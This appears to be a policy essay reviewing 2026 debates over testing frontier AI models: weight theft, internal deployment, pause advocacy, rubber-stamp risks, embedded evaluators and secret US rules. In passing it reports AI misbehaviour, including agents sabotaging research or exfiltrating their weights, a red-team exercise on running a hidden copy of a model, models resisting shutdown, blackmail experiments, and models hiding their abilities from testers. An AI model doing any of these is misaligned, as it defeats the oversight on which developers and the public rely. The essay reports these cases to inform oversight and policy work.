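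Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft of its weights, which is a risk as soon as the developer has trained the model. A company can withdraw a product or stop using the model internally, but thieves could still take the weights unless the company secures or deletes them.

A few employees with private access to a very capable model could misuse it for their own purposes, and the public would not know that it existed.

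The model could also act against its developer's wishes while doing work for the developer. METR gives the examples of an AI agent sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers, or persuading people to help it. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that training a powerful misaligned model, or using it internally, could be enough to cause a catastrophic loss of control. If they are right, testing a model just before release could be too late to prevent one.

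Companies have strong commercial reasons to use their best models internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a developer can use a new model to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest employees, and so build the next model faster. The developer gains this advantage without revealing the model to competitors or regulators. Apollo expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies, and warns that governments have limited time to prepare.

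Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Anthropic's response was close to METR's point that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

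An unreleased model also falls outside the US government's testing arrangements. Donald Trump's June order asks for access to a model before it goes to other users. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary that broadly welcomed the order, notes that it does not help with internal use or the theft of weights. A stronger law could make matters worse if it covered only releases, because a company that expected a government to block its new model could keep the model, use it for research, and never submit it for testing.

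The obvious reply is to test earlier. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before employees start using a model widely, and that they forecast a model's abilities before training it. METR has also begun to study the companies themselves. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Landmark new METR report*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin describes how a specialist spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious version of Claude and working out how it could run a hidden copy of itself. The exercise examined the company's defences as well as the model, and pre-release tests don't normally cover those defences.

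Tests of finished products also help a little, because the model a company sells is usually close to one its staff have been using.

Earlier tests would answer much of METR's criticism but would do less to satisfy MIRI, because a test during training still needs some warning sign to detect. Developers' safety plans often assume that a mild form of a dangerous ability will appear first and leave time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The gap between the mild form and the dangerous one could be so short that both appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement in training could produce both at once. Cyber tests give mixed evidence on this point. Models' scores on UK AISI's tests rose visibly over several years, but the institute was still surprised by how soon its hardest cyber range was solved.

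The government would also need permission, and companies have less reason to show an outsider a research model than a product they are about to launch. METR itself recommends measures that are not tests, though tests can check some of them: better security, monitoring of the AI agents working inside the companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and public disclosure of how a company decides to continue.

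### No agreed result that would stop a company

Pause advocates object that testing is of little use if nobody has agreed to act on the results. Alfour makes this objection most directly in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from early 2026. Apollo Research had explained in a public document how its tests were supposed to reduce risk. Two of its assumptions were that regulations would require outside audits and that they would require action after a worrying result. Alfour responded, "There is no such regulation." As far as Alfour knew, no outside test had ever led to a model being blocked, delayed or restricted before its release.

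The claim about regulation was too strong even then. A reader who replied to the essay listed the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. But the EU's law does not name a test score at which officials must restrict a model.

The claim about releases also soon went out of date. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request while officials examined the model. According to the commentary on Trump's order, the government had also vetoed some plans to give more organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected partners. The commentary predicted that every leading developer would join the supposedly voluntary scheme because refusing the president would be too dangerous.

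Governments can therefore hold a model back, whatever the terms of the formal agreements. But Alfour is still right that governments have not said in advance which result would make them do so. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, went on sale five months later.

Barnett and Thiergart propose "conservative red lines" to fill this gap. A developer would commit to halting development if a model reached a set score, and to resuming only once it had a principled argument that continuing was safe. Outsiders would have to be able to check that it had kept this commitment. Because tests miss things, the line should be far below the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

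Pause advocates also predict that a company's promise to stop would fail. When a model crosses the line, the company will have strong reasons to apply a quick, incomplete fix, and it may argue that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping. This argument is awkward for testers, who make it themselves when they decline to certify a model as safe. If uncertainty about the tests excuses a company that fails one, the tests can only ever allow companies to continue.

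Several readers of Alfour's essay replied that it had the order of events wrong. They argued that lawmakers find it hard to require a test nobody knows how to run, but if institutes already have methods that work, a law only has to make using them compulsory. One reader compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which won much stronger powers over new medicines in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, and could use them because earlier laws had prepared the agency to do so.

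The comparison supports the case for building institutes before there is a law. It also illustrates what pause advocates fear most, because the extra powers came after people had been hurt. Someone who believes the world could not recover from the first disaster will not accept a plan that relies on learning from it.

Others besides pause advocates think that tests need consequences. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, an essay by a contributor to the position paper on strategic behaviour, argues that evaluation is much less useful without other tools, such as commitments and penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses UK AISI and counts its inability to block a release as the institute's clearest failure, but concludes that even compulsory tests would be insufficient if a model could hide its abilities from the testers.

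### Whether testing makes the race look safe

Alfour's most serious charge is that testing does harm by reversing the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Alfour thinks a company should therefore have to prove beyond doubt that its research will not kill everyone. Under testing, the company may instead continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

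Alfour also argues that the testers are not independent. The companies decide who gets access, when, and on what terms of secrecy. Alfour quotes METR's chief executive, who told an interviewer that METR's work until then had not amounted to "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements barred its staff from raising the alarm. People inside testing organisations reportedly told Alfour that they would lose access if they criticised the companies publicly. Many senior testers used to work for the developers, including three of UK AISI's leading figures.

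On this account, the public hears that independent experts are examining AI but hears nothing from them about extinction, so it concludes that the problem is being handled. Testing also takes talented people and charitable money that could have gone into campaigning for a law. Alfour considers it plausible that the whole testing effort should stop.

Some of this is well founded. The companies do control access, and UK AISI's 17 days without new models in September 2026 showed how quickly testers can lose it. Testers who expect to need a company's cooperation again have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

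The complaint about staff ties to AI companies is weaker. One reader pointed out that financial regulators also hire from the firms they supervise, because few others understand the business. Alfour's essay mentions that the former head of safety at the American institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Another reader objected that this had been nine years earlier and proved little about the official's decisions. Neither reader disputed that a tester with no ties to the companies would be better, if one with the expertise could be found.

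UK AISI's record counts against the idea that a government tester must end up as a public relations office for the industry. Its directors sent the prime minister their warning in November 2026, the institute published an account of its own July accident, and people arguing for regulation now routinely cite its figures on the pace of progress. Alfour could not have known this when writing the essay, which cites a search that found no page on UK AISI's website containing the word "extinction".

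The effect on politicians is harder to judge. Alfour offers no evidence that testing has drawn effort away from legislation, and the readers who credited testers with helping to pass laws offered none for their claim. The events of 2026 support both sides. Alarm about Mythos Preview led Trump, who had been hostile to regulation, to sign an order on testing. But Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' fears that the order provided "only performative reassurances" and hardly changed how companies release models.

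Whether a published test result makes people complacent probably depends on what the government says. Reporting the weaknesses it found does not make anyone complacent, but saying that the model passed might. So might saying that a certain model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, which another reader of Alfour's essay gave as an example of honest information that could leave people less worried than they should be.

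Few other pause advocates share Alfour's wish to end testing. Barnett and Thiergart want it to continue, as long as it is not the main basis for policy. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, was also more positive. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called Trump's order "an important step in the right direction" in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), but thought voluntary frameworks were not enough. PauseAI has made the most use of the companies' promises about testing.

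### PauseAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and soon opened it to all its free users. It was arguably the strongest model available at the time. Google published no safety report with the model, although the company had signed the Seoul commitments the year before.

A Google product head told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had held back its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental. For *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Fortune then asked Google whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google did not answer, although UK AISI had tested earlier Gemini models. The company published a short report on 16 April and a longer one on 28 April, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

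On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest so far, outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists the group's demands that Google accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and say for each model which governments and outside experts had tested it and when. The same page gives the group's "ultimate goal" as a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe.

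Two months later PauseAI made the same demands in an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from the British parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They include a former defence secretary, two bishops, and members of parties as far apart as the Greens and the Conservatives. PauseAI's volunteers had written to their representatives asking for support.

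TIME covered the letter and reported that Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model, which answered a question the company had avoided in April. A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by UK AISI.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* quotes two promises, and the case that Google broke the second is stronger. The first is the Seoul promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google had tested the model internally, and that wording let it decide whether outside tests were needed, so PauseAI claims only that Google broke the spirit of this promise. The second is a promise to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risk, if they were. Google went five months without doing so,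 even when journalists asked. It could reply that the commitment set no deadline, but refusing to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was also thin, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because its AI laboratory was nearby.

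PauseAI explained why it cared about such a modest promise on testing. If companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were fairly low, it asked, who would hold them to account when AI threatened human existence? It also says in its background paper that holding Google responsible would help to pass future regulation. Miller used the broken promise to argue that Britain needed real regulation, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working."

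This tactic lets a Conservative MP who would never vote for a halt to AI development sign a letter asking a company to keep its promise. The campaign got Google to disclose when it had shared the model, which no official had made it do. By July 2026 Google DeepMind was sharing its core models with UK AISI before release, although there is no evidence that the protest caused the change.

The campaign fits badly with Alfour's position, because criticizing a company for avoiding testing implies that a company that submits to it has behaved well. On its protest page, PauseAI says it wants each generation of models rigorously tested so that sudden leaps in ability do not catch people off guard, a goal that a tester at UK AISI would share. Google could have met all three demands and still developed more powerful models as fast as it liked, which is why PauseAI kept the moratorium in its text as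 the larger aim.

### What pause advocates propose instead

Instead of relying on tests, PauseAI proposes a moratorium, usually in the form of an international agreement. ControlAI offers a method of getting one, called the Direct Institutional Plan. Alfour (2026) explains in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that campaigners following the plan talk openly to lawmakers about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the policies that would prevent it. Alfour believes that most politicians have never heard the argument, and that AI policy groups waste effort on trying to seem respectable.

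This plan relies on testing less than the institutes do, but it still needs some. Alfour writes that ControlAI relies mainly on a 2023 statement in which leading experts warned of extinction. When it needs technical evidence, it uses tests of models, namely a report by the research group Palisade on models that resisted shutdown and Anthropic's experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. Alfour objects to a system of routine checks that companies can point to, and a few alarming experiments serve the campaign better.

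MIRI's researchers say they have no adequate answer, but they propose some partial measures. Alongside the red lines, they want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's staff, including the right to train the model further and use the developer's best scaffolding. The auditors would test first and the developer next, and the auditors would then review the developer's work and follow up. The researchers also want constant monitoring for signs of misalignment, more research, and much stronger security against thieves, dishonest employees and AI systems that try to copy themselves out.

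A government that adopted this list would do more testing than any government does now. The main differences from today's arrangements would be what happened after a bad result and how little a good result reassured people.

Pause advocates want a moratorium that lasts until someone can show that advanced AI is safe. But if no test can show that a model is safe, as they argue, no company could get out of the halt by passing one. Barnett and Thiergart hope that research will eventually allow safety to rest on a real understanding of how these systems work, but they do not know how long that would take. Supporters of a pause can accept an indefinite halt, given what they think is at stake. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may prefer imperfect tests to a halt with no definite end.

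## Why researchers close to the developers back testing but fear a rubber stamp

Conditional-scaling researchers depend on testing more than the other two camps do. They would let companies build stronger models as long as each new level of ability comes with suitable precautions, so someone has to test which level a model has reached. If the tests are weak or ignored, companies will do more paperwork but develop models as they would have anyway. This is why some of the most detailed complaints about testing come from professional testers.

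### Promises that depend on a measurement

A company in this camp might promise not to release a model that can help a beginner make a pathogen until its safeguards can hold off an expert attacker. That promise has no effect until someone determines what the model can do.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain how such a promise should work. They belong to SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management. They say a company should first decide how much risk it will accept, stated as the probability and severity of a harm. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on virology tasks, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the hours an expert needs to jailbreak the model. Once the danger score passes its threshold, the protection score has to reach its own threshold. If it can't, the company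 should pause development or deployment until it can.

Government testers can measure both, since they test a model's abilities with its safeguards off and then attack the safeguards. Companies can do this too, but they save money when a model gets a low danger score or a high protection score, so they have a reason to accept flattering results. Competition makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge risk relative to what their competitors' models already do, which could lower standards across the industry. A tester who gives every company's model the same tasks can compare them on a scale that no single company controls.

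The promises are often too vague for any test result to trigger them. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over serious steps such as pausing development.

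The grades show whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the company keeps it, and companies may have improved their frameworks since 2025. But the grades still point to a problem that better testing can't solve. Even if UK AISI measured a model's virology skills perfectly, a company that had promised to act on "severe" risk could decide that the score was not severe.

California's law may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because a framework that promises less is harder to violate. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as a violation.

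OpenAI proposed something more specific on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the leading companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would apply conditional scaling to the whole industry and require a measurement that rivals could trust.

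The suggested measurement was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each step in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word (in practice, the fragment of a word) that actually comes next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. The proposed limits would stop companies from going below a certain perplexity without permission or proof of safeguards. OpenAI also released figures for its own models over time, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

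Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

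A government tester could measure a model's perplexity in an afternoon, but the result would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. UK AISI's cyber ranges test abilities much closer to the dangerous ones, but they are harder to turn into a single threshold that every company accepts, and the strongest models quickly become too capable for them. A workable agreement would probably need both kinds of measurement.

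### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A test is a rubber stamp if no possible finding would have changed the decision it is supposed to inform, but the company or the government still cites it as reassurance. If nobody uses such a test as reassurance, it is just research.

Outsiders usually see only one test result. When a model does well and the company releases it, nobody can observe what the company would have done after a bad result. But it helps to know what rules the company wrote down beforehand, what it did after earlier bad results, and whether the test could have produced a bad result at all.

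A dangerous flaw can change a decision only if testers find it, they report it candidly, and someone with authority acts. If, for example, the chances of these steps were 50%, 80% and 50%, the flaw would have a 20% chance of changing the decision (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). If any one of the chances is zero, the test is useless as a check.

Whether testing is a rubber stamp also depends on whether the decision is about fixing a model or launching it. CAISI's findings led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent, but a "Critical" cyber rating did not delay the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6, but at the White House's request and before officials had finished examining the model, so the delay is not evidence that a finding would have stopped the launch.

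Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects to the narrow access that companies give outside evaluators. The evaluators are more guarded. Two nonprofits, Apollo Research and Transluce, obtained the right to tell the public how OpenAI had limited their work. It is fairly safe to infer that they wanted this because they did not want to appear to vouch for more than they had checked.

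### Access, time and scope

Testers who need a company's permission risk losing access if they are blunt. People were already complaining about this in 2024 in the comments on the online post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. A member of SecureBio, which studies biological risks, wrote there that the organisation wanted to test models before release and that the US government should require companies to allow it. Otherwise, each company would decide for itself. Anthropic has since chosen SecureBio as one of its evaluators, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but other companies could still refuse.

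Testers have published unwelcome results even though they depend on companies for access to models. UK AISI reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, and the companies kept giving it models. A company that shut out a well-known tester after a critical report would invite questions about what it was hiding. This protection is weaker for small organisations and for findings that never become public.

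A short test can find a problem with a model, but it can't give much assurance that there isn't one. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough to find that the model could beat its hardest cyber range, because computers can run many attempts at once. If the model had failed, there would have been serious doubt about whether someone with more time could have made it succeed. Human red teaming is also hard to speed up, since an expert who needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak can't do it in an afternoon.

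Testers also see only part of the evidence they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outsiders only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the company is about to release. It argues that testing only that version could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

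Apollo repeats the pause advocates' points about internal use and models that recognise tests, and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. A tester with access only to the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. This matters especially to conditional-scaling researchers, because those procedures are often what the company has promised in return for being allowed to continue. Apollo has a stake in this, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the post, but its argument holds regardless.

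A narrow test is legitimate if everyone describes it as narrow. The danger is that someone will report "we found no serious hacking risk" as "the government approved this model". Something like that may have happened when people close to the matter called Claude Fable 5 "approved". The June executive order covers only hacking, so it could cause the same confusion on a larger scale.

### Testers who know the people they test

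In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

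These ties don't show that anyone altered a finding. METR published the disclosure itself, and Gyges credits it for doing so. Alfour's similar complaint about UK AISI's senior staff doesn't show altered findings either. But this kind of bias would be hard to see from outside even if it were common, because it would consist of questions nobody asked or sentences somebody softened.

The field is too small to avoid such ties, so companies have started to write rules for managing them. Anthropic now expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people can move between roles. Rules on money are easy to check, but nobody has a good rule for friendships between evaluators and company staff.

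### Secrecy in the American system

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including then national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order signed the week before. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre already did. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI days earlier.

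ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing. A pause could have been reasonable while officials wrote new rules, but they had finished by 1 August. Gizmodo's account concerns reports to the public, so developers may still have received every finding. If so, testing could still improve their products, but outsiders had lost their best means of checking whether it did.

The new rules are secret too. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the government had classified the hacking benchmarks and the thresholds that decide which models the scheme covers. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies being tested knew more about the terms than Congress or the public did.

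Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand government records, and sued on 1 September. The group wants rigorous testing of frontier models, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). But it objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, through a process with no basis in law and no outside oversight. It also argues that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies has not earned blind trust.

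Allen's description overstates the formal rules, because the scheme is voluntary and the executive order rules out preclearance. It seems more accurate given how officials handled GPT-5.6 and Mythos.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms given to companies that join a related clearinghouse, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal authority for all of this. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages,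 and withheld all of them.

One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions. The classification exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified, though officials may have classified it later, or it may repeat some of the secret thresholds. The exemption for internal discussions also seems odd, because three companies saw the document in draft.

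Some secrecy is sensible. Publishing a benchmark lets a developer train its model on the answers, and publishing a detailed threshold could reveal to a hostile government which abilities American spies worry about most. But the government could still disclose who decides, how long a review lasts, what follows a bad result, and how a company can appeal. ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Someone checking whether an American review of an AI model was a rubber stamp can't see the threshold, the score or the rule connecting them.

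### Political control

Two former officials were the sources for the ABC News report that the centre's staff answered informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics in the report said the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, the only critic quoted by name, said more generally that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy.

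The centre is poorly placed to resist pressure. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In late November, Jay Clayton, the president's intelligence chief, also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, which had withheld the framework (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton already had AI duties, so one person now oversees American intelligence, much of the administration's AI policy and the office holding the secret rules.

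None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding, and closeness to the president might help the centre get companies and agencies to take it seriously. There is no published example of the White House suppressing a particular bad result, but the halt in publication would make one hard to find.

Political control could also do the opposite of rubber-stamping and block a model that tested well. A reportedly good result from the Commerce Department's own testers did not protect Claude Fable 5 from the June freeze. For a researcher who favors conditional scaling, both failures do the same harm, because a company has little reason to spend money on better safeguards if its permission to continue depends on its relations with the White House.

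UK AISI is open to some of the same pressure because it is part of the government and ministers control its budget. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as trying to strike a delicate balance between keeping up with the developers and answering louder calls for regulation. So far its record is better, since it still publishes results for named models and told the public about its own July accident.

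The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use federally funded research centres as assessors would reduce this risk by separating the people who test from those who decide. Publishing a general version of the criteria would also reduce it. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, went further and urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They wanted agencies to test models for security threats and for attempts to escape from test environments. Meanwhile, companies have begun to give outsiders access on terms the companies set.

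### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman promised something similar for OpenAI.

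Gyges rejected the comparison with banks because a supervisor's authority comes from the state, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is right, and it is the main difference between an embedded evaluator and a regulator. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff for the job.

METR's team started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access to its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody else can repeat the team's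 work if only those six people can see the evidence.

Before the new arrangement let its staff look for themselves, METR reviewed Anthropic's documents from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it received a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

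METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result from this kind of access, shows what such access can and can't achieve. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to conditional-scaling researchers because a company whose AI builds the next AI could pass several danger thresholds before anyone finished testing for the first.

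*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public account of the speed-up from AI differed from its confidential one. The public report in August put the speed-up well above zero but short of a doubling. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

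Anthropic's statement was accurate but misleading, and an outsider who could read only the public version would not have known. METR corrected Anthropic on this sensitive subject within weeks of starting work there, which counts against the idea that embedded evaluators merely lend companies credibility.

But readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up, which is a fair concern for a company that says it wants the industry to slow down. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides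 were uncertain about it.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms, which compare with METR's at Anthropic as follows:

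| Evaluator and company | Size and length | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks and safety practices across the company | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine attempts to control them or their successors | Access within an agreed scope, and restrictions on talking to staff |
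| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access, can request redactions, and bars publication about internal-only models |

Transluce is unusually open about the conditions of its work with OpenAI. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space, and Transluce takes no other payment from it. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

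The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because it covers the models that worry Apollo and METR most. Transluce can include its findings about those models in the full report it gives to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even with most of it hidden, the assessment is a real check if the committee would delay a project after a bad report, but outsiders can't tell whether it would.

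Apollo's pilot covers more of the development process. Its team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. These are some of the gaps Apollo complained about in September.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before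 any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz takes the most sensible view. He welcomes good evaluators doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but insists that this is not the access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge.

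Embedded evaluators avoid some of the problems that hamper government testers, because they have more than a few days and can study a company's procedures as well as its models. They still depend on the company for access, and they lack the state's secret knowledge of weapons and its power to act. A government institute with its own staff inside the companies could combine the strengths of both, but no current arrangement provides for this.

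### The White House accord and its auditors

The agreement OpenAI had in mind was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which lets CAISSI test its models, did not sign.

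The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company deals with the problems.

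In one respect this is better than testing a finished model, because it covers training and checks whether a company's precautions work. It also lets bad news reach people who can overrule a product team. Stelling and colleagues had found such arrangements largely missing a year earlier, when seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

But a company can satisfy the accord without letting any government see its model. The auditor may be independent, but the company hires it and can presumably replace it. The company does not have to publish the audit or hold back a model that does badly. The accord creates no new legal duty, though it says a law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

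The administration has since set some deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who start on time will therefore work for about a month before the standards are due. Whether they can fail a company will depend on what the standards require and whether the companies write them.

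## Why advocates of a national lead support testing, and where they split

The auditors hired under the White House accord will check how well each company controls its own models. Advocates of a national lead worry more about attackers. They want their government to learn early how a new model could help a hacker or a terrorist, and how soon China will match it.

### Early warning and rival models

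The Trump administration made a case for testing in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its national strategy for AI. The plan argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing an American model therefore also helps predict the risks of Chinese ones.

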